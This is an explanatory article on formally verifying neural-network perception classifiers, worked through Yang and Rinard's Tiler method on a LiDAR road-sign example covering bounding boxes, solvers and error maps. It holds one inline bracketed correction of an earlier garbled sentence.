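# Formal verification of perception classifiers over sensor position and object geometry

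## What it means to prove a classifier correct over a range of positions and shapes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. For a vehicle's perception software, which labels what the sensors return, the aim is to prove that the label is correct for every sensor position in a stated range and every object shape in a stated family. If its sensor model is accurate, such a proof gives a guarantee that road tests and test images cannot, because tests check positions and shapes one at a time.

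A road sign makes the problem concrete. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, simulated a flat sign on a pole and a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures the distance to the first thing each beam hits. Their LiDAR sends out 1,024 beams in a 32-by-32 grid. For each beam it reports one number, the return: a distance in the scene's own length units, or 300 if the beam hits nothing nearer than that. Let the sign be a square with sides of 10 units. The geometry of the scene then fixes which beams land on the square from any position, and what they measure before noise:

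| Sensor position | Beams that hit the square | Distances they return |
|---|---|---|
| 30 units away, head-on | 196 | 30.0 to 30.8 |
| 60 units away, head-on | 36 | 60.0 to 60.2 |
| 30 units away, 45° to the side | 120 | 27.1 to 33.3 |
| 60 units away, 45° to the side | 32 | 56.6 to 62.5 |

The correct label is "square" in all four rows, but the sensor readings differ greatly. When the sensor faces the sign head-on, doubling the distance removes more than four fifths of the returns from the sign. Moving the sensor to the side makes the square appear as a narrow upright patch whose measured distances span about six units.

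The classifier here is a neural network that turns the 1,024 numbers into three scores, one each for square, triangle and circle, and the highest score decides the label. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a switch that is off for negative sums and on for positive ones, which it lets through unchanged. The textbook's smallest network computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 1 gives 3 and an input of −1 gives 0. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function. It is very large, but its properties can be proved like those of any other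 function.

The usual way to check such a function is to try it on many positions, but a network can be right at two tested positions and wrong somewhere between them. The input can change sharply over a small distance. When the sensor backs away from the square, head-on, from 30.7 to 30.8 units, the outermost ring of 52 beams slides off the edge of the square. Two of them land on the pole, and the readings of the other 50 jump from about 31 units to about 250 or more because those beams now hit distant ground or nothing at all. When the sensor views the square from an angle, the beams leave it a few at a time, so many different arrays lie between any two tested positions.

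Yang and Rinard also compared testing with proof in a second simulated scene, where a network estimates a camera's sideways offset from the centre of a road over a range of 80 units. They sampled camera positions at a spacing of 0.05 and found a maximum error of 9.12 units. They then proved that no position in the range gives an error above 12.66 units. The true worst-case error lies between these two figures, and sampling alone establishes only the lower bound.

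### Stable labels and right labels

Most proofs about perception networks concern robustness, which is a weaker property than a driver would want. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), which describes a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, gives the standard definition. For a small number ε, a network is robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to x₀ and to every input whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

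A network can meet this definition and still give the wrong label. For example, a network that labels every input "square" is robust everywhere but misclassifies every triangle and circle. In practice, x₀ comes from a labelled data set, so a verifier can start from an example that the network is known to classify correctly. The proof then extends that correct label to inputs close to x₀, but it doesn't cover positions whose returns are further from x₀.

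If ε is large enough to include the returns from other positions, the region can also include returns from a sign of a different shape. Between 30.7 and 30.8 units, the returns of some beams jump from 31 to 300, so ε has to be about 269 units for the region around the square sign's returns at 30.7 to include those at 30.8. A circular sign 10 units across, also at 30.7 units, differs from the square only in the beams that pass outside the circle, and those returns differ by no more than ε. The circle's returns therefore also fall inside the region, and a network that was robust over the whole region would have to classify the circle as a square.

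Correctness compares the label with the world. Yang and Rinard state it with a state space S, which contains every situation to be covered, here the distance, angle and shape of the sign; an observation process g, the model of the sensor, which says which inputs each state can produce; and the true label λ(s) of each state s. The classifier f is correct if

f(x) = λ(s) for every state s in S and every input x in g(s).

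Researchers took a while to arrive at this formula because they had long considered correctness out of reach for perception. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, noted that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, the ideal being agreement with a human observer. They therefore defined safety as an unchanged label in the neighbourhood of one image. Albarghouthi calls a proof of full functional correctness unrealistic for deep learning because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that if we could write such a definition, we probably would not need a neural network anymore.

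The difficulty is specific to raw sensor data. Lemesle and colleagues contrast such data with the inputs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks take in distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can write a requirement directly on those inputs, for example that the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. When the input is an array of 1,024 distances, no short rule on the entries picks out the arrays that represent a square sign, which include the four in the table and countless others. There is also no precise description of the inputs that a network will meet in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report that specifications therefore usually cover small regions around the training examples, which makes them robustness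 specifications again.

Yang and Rinard describe the scene and use a sensor model to compute the arrays of distances. For example, they place a square sign in the scene and compute what the sensor would measure from every position in the range. The label doesn't have to be defined in terms of distances, because whoever set up the scene chose the shape. This approach seems sound to me only for the scenes it describes. The specification covers flat signs of fixed size with nothing in front of them, so it excludes bent signs and signs behind branches.

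[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The guarantee reaches only as far as the scene does: the specification covers flat signs of fixed size with nothing in front of them, and a bent sign or one behind a branch lies outside it."]

### Bounding the output over a whole region

A state space with continuous distances and angles contains infinitely many states, so a verifier has to check them in groups. Yang and Rinard divide the space into small tiles and enclose the inputs from each tile in a bounding box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every beam. The verifier then needs to analyze only the network, to check whether it labels every array in the box correctly.

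Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's output over a range of inputs. It calculates lower and upper limits for each operation in turn. For example, if y = ReLU(2a − b), and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0. Adding the limits shows that 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so y lies between 0 and 2 for every a and b in that range. Both limits are exact here, because a = 1 and b = 0 give 2, and a = 0 and b = 1 give 0.

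To prove a label correct, the verifier computes a lower bound on a margin, which is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. If that bound is above zero over the whole box, the correct label scores higher than the rival everywhere in the box (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026). The square sign requires two margins, one against the triangle and one against the circle.

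Interval arithmetic takes little compute, roughly two runs of the network per box, but it loses information, which can make a proof fail. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(a) is always 0, but if a ranges from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1 because it does not track that the two terms are equal. Now suppose "square" scores ReLU(a) + 0.5 and "circle" scores ReLU(a). The true margin is 0.5 for every a, but the computed range runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the verifier cannot rule out "circle". If the range of a is split into thirds, the computed margin on each third is at least 0.5 − 0.33, or about 0.17, which proves "square" for the whole range.

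Interval bounds get looser with each layer of a deep network, and according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) they often end up too wide to be useful. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that better training cannot fully fix this, because for some data sets of three points on a line, no ReLU network can classify the points in a way that interval analysis fully confirms. Tighter methods keep track of the variables that terms share. For instance, the zonotopes in PyRAT represent a value a between 0 and 1 as 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, so that a − a cancels to zero.

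Exact methods treat the on and off cases of each ReLU separately. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of these cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Quickly computed bounds still help, because they can show that a ReLU's input never changes sign over the box, which leaves only one case to check. For networks too large for these methods, there are statistical guarantees such as randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input.

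### What a proof settles and what a failed proof leaves open

A verifier can return true, false or unknown. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call it sound if every claim it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true claim true. Either property is easy to get alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Testing is complete if "no error found" counts as "true", because a test never finds an error where none exists, but it is unsound because it can miss errors. Interval arithmetic is sound and incomplete. Soundness matters more for safety, and Meng and colleagues observe that recent verifiers commonly give up completeness to stay sound on larger networks.

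Soundness holds only under certain assumptions, including the sensor model and exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that verifiers bound the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its results in ways that vary with the hardware. The verifier may also contain bugs. To address this, Cordeiro and colleagues describe having the verifier write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. *TorchLean* (2026) does such checking in the proof assistant Lean. When a region is cut into pieces, it checks that the pieces cover the whole region and that the property holds on each.

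The classifier may still be right throughout a tile when the verifier fails to prove it. In the example above with a margin of 0.5, the bounds were too loose, although the classifier was right on every input in the box. A proof can also fail because the box contains arrays that no position in the tile produces. For example, the box for a tile covering the head-on step from 30.7 to 30.8 units lets each of the 50 jumping beams independently take any value from about 31 up to its background distance. This allows 2⁵⁰ combinations of beams on and off the sign, but head-on the sensor produces only two, with all 50 beams on the sign or all 50 off it. If the network classifies one of the ragged outlines in between as a circle, the verifier has found a real mistake, but on an array that no head-on position can produce. Thinner tiles don't remove these outlines, because any tile that includes the distance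 at which the ring leaves the square, about 30.77 units, lets the same 50 beams vary independently.

A suspected error therefore needs two checks: whether the network gives the wrong label when run on the offending array, and whether any state in the tile could have produced that array. If both are true, the verifier has found an error that a vehicle could encounter. Until then the tile is unverified, and a designer who needs a guarantee has to treat it as a place where the label may be wrong. Dividing the tile into smaller ones often lets the verifier prove the region correct, because both the box and the bounds become tighter. If the network does mislabel part of the region, dividing it further only narrows down the location of the error.

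## A LiDAR classifier of road signs, checked from every position in a range

Yang and Rinard's method, Tiler, takes a trained network and a description of a scene. For each tile of the state space, it either proves the network correct or reports that it could not. The road sign from the previous section is one of their two test cases. The scene is simple enough to follow a single tile through by hand, and doing so reveals a gap in one step.

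### What the network has to get right

The sign's head sits on a post 40 units high and 2 wide, with the centre of the head at the top of the post, and it is a square with 10-unit sides, an equilateral triangle with 10-unit sides or a circle 10 units across. The sensor is also 40 units above the ground and always points at the centreline of the sign. Only its distance d and its angle θ vary, with θ = 0 meaning head-on. With the shape c as a third entry, the state space is

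S = {(d, θ, c) : 30 ≤ d ≤ 60, −45° ≤ θ ≤ 45°, c is square, triangle or circle}.

If the head were 75 cm across, the sensor would be between 2.25 and 4.5 metres away, which is close range for a road sign.

The observation process g describes the LiDAR. The sensor sends one beam through the centre of each cell in an imaginary 32-by-32 grid, which is 4 units in front of it and has cells 0.1 units wide. Each beam has a horizontal and a vertical offset, which identify where it crosses the grid. Neighbouring beams land 0.75 units apart on a head-on sign at distance 30, and 1.5 units apart at distance 60. Each reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. The ground truth λ(d, θ, c) is the shape c.

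A vehicle on the road has the array x of 1,024 readings but doesn't know the state that produced it. Yang and Rinard therefore define the set of true labels that are compatible with x,

f̂(x) = {λ(s) : s is in S and x is in g(s)},

and set the error e(x) of the network to 0 if its label agrees with every member of that set, and to 1 otherwise. If a square and a circle could produce the same array, f̂(x) would contain both labels, and every possible network would have an error of 1 there.

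So it matters how different the shapes look to the sensor. The corners that a square has and a circle lacks cover about 21.5 square units. Dividing by the area per beam suggests that the two shapes differ by about 38 beams at distance 30 and about 10 at distance 60. The beams sit on a fixed grid, though, and the exact head-on counts are rather different:

| Distance, head-on | Beams on the square | Beams on the circle | Difference |
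|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 196 | 140 | 56 |
| 56 | 64 | 44 | 20 |
| 60 | 36 | 32 | 4 |

At the far end of the range, only four of the 1,024 beams read differently for a square and a circle. Each of the four differs clearly, reading about 60 for the square and 300 for the circle.

### Five steps and a theorem

For a classifier, Tiler works as follows.

1. Divide S into tiles S₁, S₂, … that together cover all of it.
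2. For each tile, list the true labels that occur in it. A tile with two labels can't pass, so every tile here contains a single shape cᵢ.
3. Compute a bounding box Bᵢ that contains every array the states in the tile can produce.
4. For each rival label k, compute a lower bound on the margin of cᵢ over k for all arrays in Bᵢ.
5. Set the tile's error bound eᵢ to 0 if all of these lower bounds are at least zero, and to 1 if not.

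The coarser main grid has 90 one-degree intervals of angle and 60 intervals of distance, or 5,400 tiles per shape. The distance intervals are equal steps in 1/d, so the nearest tile is 0.25 units deep and the furthest almost a full unit. The sign's width in the beam grid is proportional to 1/d, so each step moves the sign's edges by the same fraction of a cell. Each additional variable multiplies the number of tiles, so if the sensor's height also varied over 60 intervals, there would be 324,000 tiles per shape.

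By the soundness theorem, the network labels an array x correctly if every box containing x belongs to a tile with eᵢ = 0. To prove this, suppose some state s produced x. By step 1, s lies in some tile, and by step 3, x lies in that tile's box. Steps 4 and 5 guarantee that the tile's label scores higher than every other label throughout the box, so the network outputs that label for x. By step 2, that label is the true shape at s. If eᵢ = 0 for every tile, the classifier is correct on the entire state space.

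The theorem has to refer to every box containing x because boxes can overlap. An array might lie both in the box of a tile that passed, where the sign is square, and in the box of a tile that failed, where the sign is round. The vehicle can't tell which tile it is in, so the proof for the first tile alone does not show that the label is correct.

The theorem needs a small repair because Step 5 accepts a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie. If a network gave all three shapes a score of 0 on every input, all its margins would be 0 and Tiler would pass every tile, even though the network can't tell the shapes apart. Yang and Rinard require margins strictly above zero in their lecture slides, *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, and the proof is valid with that condition. Exact ties are improbable in a trained network with real-valued scores, so the error probably has no practical effect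 on their results.

With strict margins, the theorem also requires tiles small enough that boxes with different labels don't overlap. If two such boxes share an array, they can't both pass, because the network gives that array only one label. Suppose each shape had a single tile covering the whole head-on range from 30 to 60. The square's box would then contain the noise-free scan of a circle at distance 40, because every beam that always hits the square also hits this circle, and every beam that misses the circle also misses the square from further back. No network could then pass both tiles.

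### One tile by hand

Take the nearest tile just off head-on, with d between 30 and 30.25 and θ between 0° and 1°, and a round sign. A beam that passes the grid at offset t′ to the side and q′ up has slopes t = t′/4 and q = q′/4. It meets the plane of the sign at a distance of

d · √(1 + t² + q²) / (1 + t · tan θ).

For a beam next to the centre, with both offsets 0.05, this gives values between 30.00 and 30.25 units over the tile. Tiler then widens the limits by five standard deviations of the noise, or 1.5 units, on each side. The beam's range in the box therefore runs from 28.5 to 31.75, a width of 3.25 units, of which 3 come from the noise.

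The beam at offsets 0.65 and 0.15, by contrast, hits the sign's head from some positions and misses it from others. From 30 units away, exactly head-on, it passes 5.003 units from the centre of a head whose radius is 5, so it misses and reads 300. From the same distance at 1°, it passes 4.990 units from the centre and reads 30.3, so the box has to include both readings.

| Offsets (across, up) | What the beam meets within the tile | Limits in the box |
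|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05 | The sign | 28.5 to 31.75 |
| 0.65, 0.15 | The sign or the sky | 28.8 to 301.5 |
| 0.15, −0.65 | The sign or the ground | 28.9 to 251.1 |
| 1.55, 1.55 | The sky | 298.5 to 301.5 |

The two edge beams in the table and their mirror images above or below the sensor's level all behave this way. Each edge beam switches together with its mirror image. The second pair touches the sign only from a tiny corner of the tile, where the first pair already touches it. Without noise, the sensor can therefore produce only three on-off patterns for these four beams, but the box contains all sixteen. The box also contains arrays that no position in the tile can produce, in which an edge beam reads 150, as if it had hit something far behind the sign.

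Each reading r is rescaled to 1 − r/300 before it enters the network, which makes the central beam's range about 0.011 wide and that of an edge beam against the sky about 0.91 wide. Each filter in the network's first layer covers a 4-by-4 patch of beams. If a filter's weights are of similar size, one edge beam adds more than five times as much uncertainty to the filter's sum as the other fifteen beams together. For a square sign in the same tile, no beam switches, and every range is between 3 and 3.5 units wide before rescaling. A tile's difficulty therefore depends heavily on whether an edge of the sign crosses a beam there.

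### Where the beam limits come from, and a corner they miss

Tiler finds these limits by computing what each beam hits from a few critical positions in the tile. These are the four corners and, if the tile contains the angle at which the beam meets the sign squarely from the side, a fifth position at that angle and the nearest distance. At that angle the beam lands closest to the sign's centreline. If the beam hits the sign from some critical positions and the background from others, Tiler gives it the wide range. If it hits the background from all of them, Tiler treats it as hitting the background from every position in the tile.

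The tile's corners are enough to bound each beam's distance reading. By the formula above, the distance to the sign's plane rises steadily with d and either only rises or only falls as θ grows, so its extremes are at the corners. A beam that misses the sign gives the same reading from every position, because the sensor's height is fixed and the ground is flat. Along the tile's nearest edge, though, a beam may move off the sign partway along, and its shortest reading then occurs between two corners. Yang and Rinard handle this by including the distance to the sign's plane at the nearer of the two corners, even if the beam misses the sign there. This makes the lower limit slightly too low, which is safe.

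The weak point is the previous step, which determines what a beam can hit. Yang and Rinard state without proof that the cases found at the critical positions are the only ones in the tile, but this is false for the corners of the square.

The reason is that the beam's landing point moves in two directions at once as the sensor swings around. On a steeply angled view, increasing θ moves the landing point of a beam near the sign's upper corner outwards and downwards. A beam can therefore start just above the top edge, cut across the corner and end up just beyond the side. The starting grid for their adaptive tiling, which splits failed tiles further, has 45 intervals of angle and 30 of distance, and one of its tiles shows the problem. It spans distances from 33.33 to 33.96 and angles from 31° to 33°. The beam with offsets 0.55 and 0.65 lands here, measured from the centre of a head that extends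 5 units each way:

| Sensor position | Across | Up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.33, 31° | 4.939 | 5.003 | Passes over the top |
| 33.33, 33° | 5.017 | 4.973 | Passes the side |
| 33.96, 31° | 5.032 | 5.098 | Misses |
| 33.96, 33° | 5.112 | 5.067 | Misses |
| 33.40, 32° | 4.987 | 4.998 | Hits the corner |

The first four rows are the corners of the tile. The fifth critical position doesn't apply, because this beam meets the sign squarely at about 8°, far outside the tile. Under the method as described, Tiler treats the beam as always reaching the sky and gives it the range from 298.5 to 301.5. But from 33.40 units and 32°, the noise-free reading is 31.4. The mirror-image beam at the lower corner has the same problem, with the ground as its background.

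The affected positions form a small triangle covering roughly a twentieth of the tile. The box doesn't contain the scans from those positions, which violates step 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to them even if Tiler passes the tile. The network may still label those scans correctly, since a single stray beam may well make no difference, but a proof is meant to cover every position and these were never checked.

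On the 90-by-60 grid, the position at 33.33 units and 32° is a corner of a tile. The beam hits the sign from there, so Tiler would detect this case. Finer tiles make such gaps smaller but don't rule them out. A safe remedy is to bound the landing point's sideways and vertical positions separately, and to treat the beam as a possible hit if the resulting rectangle touches the sign. In this tile the rectangle runs from 4.94 to 5.11 across and from 4.97 to 5.10 up, which includes the sign's corner at (5, 5), so the beam would get its wide range. This remedy would give a few more beams a wide range, so a few more tiles would probably fail.

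### What the noise margin guarantees

Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, every state has some tiny chance of producing any given array. If f̂(x) counted all of these possibilities, it would always contain all three labels and no classifier could be correct. Yang and Rinard instead widen each beam's limits by 5σ, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

The chance that one reading is off by more than 5σ is about 1 in 1.7 million, so the chance that all 1,024 readings in a scan stay within that margin is about 0.9994. If the box is otherwise correct, a scan from any state in a tile that passes lies in the box and gets the right label more than 99.9% of the time.

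That applies to a single scan. At ten scans a second, a sensor makes 36,000 an hour, and about 21 of them will contain at least one reading beyond the margin and so could fall outside the box. The proof doesn't cover scans outside the box, though the network may still classify them correctly. A reading that is off by 1.6 units instead of 1.5 is unlikely to change the result.

Widening the margin to 6σ adds only 0.6 units to each range and cuts the expected number of scans beyond it from 21 an hour to about one every 14 hours. At 4σ, the expected number would be over 2,000 an hour.

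Yang and Rinard's formula multiplies the probabilities for separate beams, which assumes that their errors are independent. This assumption has little effect on the result, because adding up the 1,024 small probabilities gives practically the same figure however the errors are related. The assumption that the noise follows a bell curve matters far more. If dust or a stray reflection caused a badly wrong reading once in a million beams, about 37 more readings an hour would fall beyond the margin, and setting the margin at any reasonable number of standard deviations would not prevent this. An engineer applying the method to a real sensor would need to measure how often its readings are badly wrong, which can't be determined from the standard deviation.

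### Checking the network with mixed-integer programming

Given the box, the rest of the problem concerns only the network. Yang and Rinard trained two kinds of network on 50,000 simulated scans of each shape, and used a different exact solver for each kind.

Their first network has ordinary real-valued weights: two layers of 4-by-4 filters, then a layer of 100 units, then the three scores. The solver has to find the smallest possible margin over the box. Everything in the network is linear except the ReLUs, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how to express those exactly with one on-off variable each. Let z be the sum going into a ReLU, y = max(0, z) its output, and l and u known limits with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is equivalent to

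y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ z − l · (1 − a),  with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. Suppose l = −1, u = 2 and z = 0.5. Then a cannot be 0, because y would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0. So a = 1, which gives the correct value, y = 0.5.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. Such a solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but the bounds loose. In the example, a = 0.5 would allow y to be as large as 1. If the margin is still positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and tries each case.

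In practice, most of the effort goes into avoiding on-off variables, since a ReLU that stays on or off throughout the box needs none. Tjeng and colleagues first compute l and u with fast interval arithmetic, then use a slower, tighter method only for the ReLUs that remain undecided. They also apply the limits on the input from the start. On one classifier of handwritten digits, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 58 seconds when they computed the ReLU limits without the restricted input range.

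A few beams at the edge of a sign can make a tile take a lot of computation to verify, because their wide ranges spread through the filters and leave more ReLUs undecided. Yang and Rinard report the same effect for large tiles in their road-camera case, where the number of undecided ReLUs rises steeply with tile size.

Seven years after Tjeng and colleagues published the encoding, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) still used it, to analyse systems that a neural network steers.

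The method is exact in theory, but the solvers calculate with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) argue in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that rounding makes real guarantees practically impossible for real-valued networks of any interesting size. They cite misclassified inputs constructed for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. Newer solvers try to fix this problem. JET, introduced in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, rounds its intervals so that they always contain the true value.

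### Checking a network made of bits

Jia and Rinard's own answer was to change the network. In a binarized network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every unit inside the network outputs 0 or 1. Each unit then does nothing more than count. Take a unit that switches on when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, where each x is a bit. Since −x₂ equals (not x₂) − 1, the condition is the same as

x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2,

which says that at least two of three statements are true. Any unit in the network can be rewritten in this way, however many inputs it has. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can then handle the whole network without rounding anything.

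The distance readings need converting too. The network rounds each rescaled reading to a multiple of a fixed step, and the encoding represents a range of possible values as the lowest value plus a row of bits, each adding one step. Extra conditions keep the bits in order so that each value has only one representation. If the step were 0.02, or six length units, the central beam in the tile above would round to the same value throughout its range and need no bits, while the edge beam against the sky would need 45 bits.

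Finally, Tiler adds the condition that some other shape scores higher than the true one. The solver then checks whether any array in the box satisfies all the conditions. The tile is verified if the solver proves that none does, and stays unverified if it finds one.

Such solvers guess a value, work out what follows from it, and when they reach a contradiction, record its cause to avoid repeating it. Jia and Rinard extended theirs to handle counts directly. For example, if at least two of three statements must be true and one is already false, the solver immediately infers that the other two are true. Ordinary SAT solvers need a count translated into many small conditions first. Handling counts directly made verification more than a hundred times faster.

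Much of the remaining speed came from training networks that are easy to verify. Jia and Rinard removed many weights evenly across the layers and penalised units that need a large count to switch. For their larger digit classifier, the penalty cut the average solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

They verified binarized networks 338 to 2,440 times faster than earlier work had verified real-valued networks of the same layout. The loss of accuracy varies a lot. The largest speed-up came on a set of small colour photographs, where the binarized network labelled 47% of test images correctly, against 61% for the real-valued one, and was provably robust on 26%, against 46%. The trade-off looks much more attractive for three clean shapes in an empty scene than for photographs.

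A solver that avoids rounding can still have programming errors. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, note that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers. Their own solver writes out a proof whenever it reports that no solution exists, and a separate, formally verified program checks it. They obtained checked proofs for 99% of such queries in their robustness benchmark, and the checking exposed a bug in their solver. With Tiler, such a checker would confirm that the network labels every array in a box correctly. It could not detect the missed corner, because the box is an input to both the solver and the checker, so the calculation of the beam limits needs a separate proof.

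## The error map of the sign classifier and how to read it

Yang and Rinard ran Tiler on both of their sign networks and coloured every tile according to the outcome. The result is an error map, with one chart for each shape of sign and the sensor's angle and distance as its two axes. Most of the map is green, which means proved correct:

| Network | Tiles per shape | Time (seconds) | Share verified |
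|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | 5,400 | 17,124 | 96.9% |
| Real-valued | 21,600 | 35,599 | 98.6% |
| Real-valued | Adaptive | 7,563 | 98.6% |
| Binarized | 5,400 | 34.9 | 96.3% |
| Binarized | 21,600 | 180.9 | 98.3% |
| Binarized | Adaptive | 34.8 | 98.3% |

These results date from 2019 and 2020, so the timings are a poor guide to the speed of current solvers. Solvers now compete every year, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025.

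With three shapes, the coarse map has 16,200 tiles and the fine one 64,800. For the real-valued network, checking four times as many tiles took only twice as long, because the average time per tile fell from 1.06 to 0.55 seconds. Smaller boxes leave fewer ReLUs undecided, which probably explains the drop. The time per tile didn't fall for the binarized network, but Tiler checked it about 490 times faster than the real-valued network on the coarse map and 200 times faster on the fine one.

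Tiler proved the real-valued network correct on triangles from every position, so the unverified tiles all belong to squares and circles, where they make up about 4.7% of the coarse map. The triangle is probably easier to recognize because it is smaller. It covers 43 square units, against 79 for the circle and 100 for the square, so far fewer beams hit it. The square and the circle are much harder to tell apart, especially from far away.

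### What the colours mean

A green tile means the solver proved the network correct there, subject to the assumptions and the missed corner described in the previous section. An orange tile means the solver ran out of time, so nothing is known about that tile. A red tile means its box contains at least one array that the network assigns to the wrong shape.

A red tile is more informative than a failed proof usually is, because both of Tiler's solvers are exact apart from rounding, so loose bounds on the network can't be the cause. More time or a smaller tile may turn an orange tile green, but more time on the same box won't change a red one.

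A red tile therefore means that the network either makes a real error at some position in the tile or fails only on arrays that no position in the tile produces. Fixing a real error requires a better network. In the other case, the box should be tighter so that it excludes those arrays.

Yang and Rinard looked at some of the misclassified arrays. In two of the examples they show, the array doesn't look like the true shape at all, so they blame the extra space in the box. In another, the array does resemble the true shape and the network still gets it wrong, which they take as a sign of a real weakness. They judged the resemblance by eye. A firmer test would search the tile for a position whose predicted readings all lie within the noise margin of the array. Only the distance and the angle are unknown, so the search should take little compute.

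### What finer tiles reveal

Verification on the coarse grid left 3.1% of the real-valued network's map unverified, and the fine grid reduced this to 1.4%. More than half of that 3.1% was therefore free of errors, because it was verified on the fine grid. The true share of positions with errors is between zero and 1.4%.

The size of the drop also suggests how the red tiles are arranged. If the network misread signs throughout a solid patch of positions, smaller tiles would leave that patch red. If the red tiles instead lay along a thin line, such as the positions where a group of beams slides off the edge of the sign, halving the tiles' width would halve the width of the red strip. The unverified share fell by slightly more than half for both networks, which fits strips much better than patches. A strip can still contain real errors, so the remaining 1.4% may not be harmless.

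Yang and Rinard expect the false alarms to shrink as the tiles do. In general they are right, but some red tiles are unavoidable, whatever the tile size and whatever the network. Consider a square sign viewed head-on from 57.5 units. Its noise-free scan lies in the box of its own tile, and also in the box of a tile for circles, the one covering distances from 56.25 to 57.14 and angles from 0° to 1°:

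| Beams | Reading from the square | Limits in the circle's box |
|---|---|---|
| 32 beams well inside both shapes | 57.5 to 57.7 | Roughly 54.8 to 58.7 |
| 4 beams near the square's corners | 57.7 | Roughly 55 to 301.5 |
| 6 beams just outside the square, above it and to the sides | 300 | Roughly 55 to 301.5 |
| 2 beams just below the square, on the post | 57.7 | Roughly 55 to 58.9 |

The remaining beams meet the same post or background in both cases and also stay within their limits.

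The conflict arises because the edge of the circle crosses the last twelve beams in the table at the same sensor distance, 56.57 units. All twelve beams hit the circle from closer in and miss it from further out. But the box also contains the combination in which the four corner beams hit and the others miss, which corresponds to a square.

No network can pass both tiles. If a network correctly answers "square", the circle's tile turns red. Thinner tiles don't help here or at the step near 30.77 units, and the noise margin of 1.5 units extends the conflict to squares slightly further away. The conflict accounts for only a handful of the roughly 500 unverified tiles on the coarse map, but it makes an entirely green map impossible. Removing it would require a tighter description of the inputs that tracks which beams switch together, which would make the solver's problem more complicated.

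Newer methods try to identify the cause of a failed tile as they draw the map. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify an emergency braking system in which a network acts on camera images, with a second network standing in for the camera. They first simulate many runs from each cell of the state space. If any run fails, they mark the cell "falsified". They then try to prove the remaining cells safe and mark any they can't prove safe "unresolved". On a benchmark where the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space unresolved, they resolved all of it.

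A falsified cell can still contain safe states, but Akinwande and colleagues count the whole cell as unsafe so that the green area can be trusted. The same first step would be easy to add to the sign map by simulating scans from a few hundred positions in each red tile and running the network on them. Any wrong label would be a confirmed error and should be shown in its own colour.

### Adaptive tiling

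Most of the sign map is easy to verify, so using small tiles everywhere wastes time. Yang and Rinard's adaptive version starts with large tiles and cuts up only the difficult ones:

1. Cover the chart for each shape with a 45-by-30 grid, which makes each tile 2° wide.
2. Run the solver on each tile for at most 5 seconds.
3. If the tile passes, keep it as it is.
4. If it fails or the solver runs out of time, halve the tile in both distance and angle, and return to step 2 with the four pieces.
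5. Stop cutting when the tiles are 0.5° wide.

A tile can be cut at most twice, from 2° to 1° to 0.5°. The smallest tiles are the same size as those of the fine grid, which explains why the two approaches verify the same share of the map. The adaptive run took about a fifth of the time.

The saving depends on most tiles passing early. If none passed before the last round, the solver would check 85,050 tiles, compared with 64,800 on the fine grid. Large tiles also make Tiler's missed corner worse, and adaptive tiling does not recheck a large tile that has passed.

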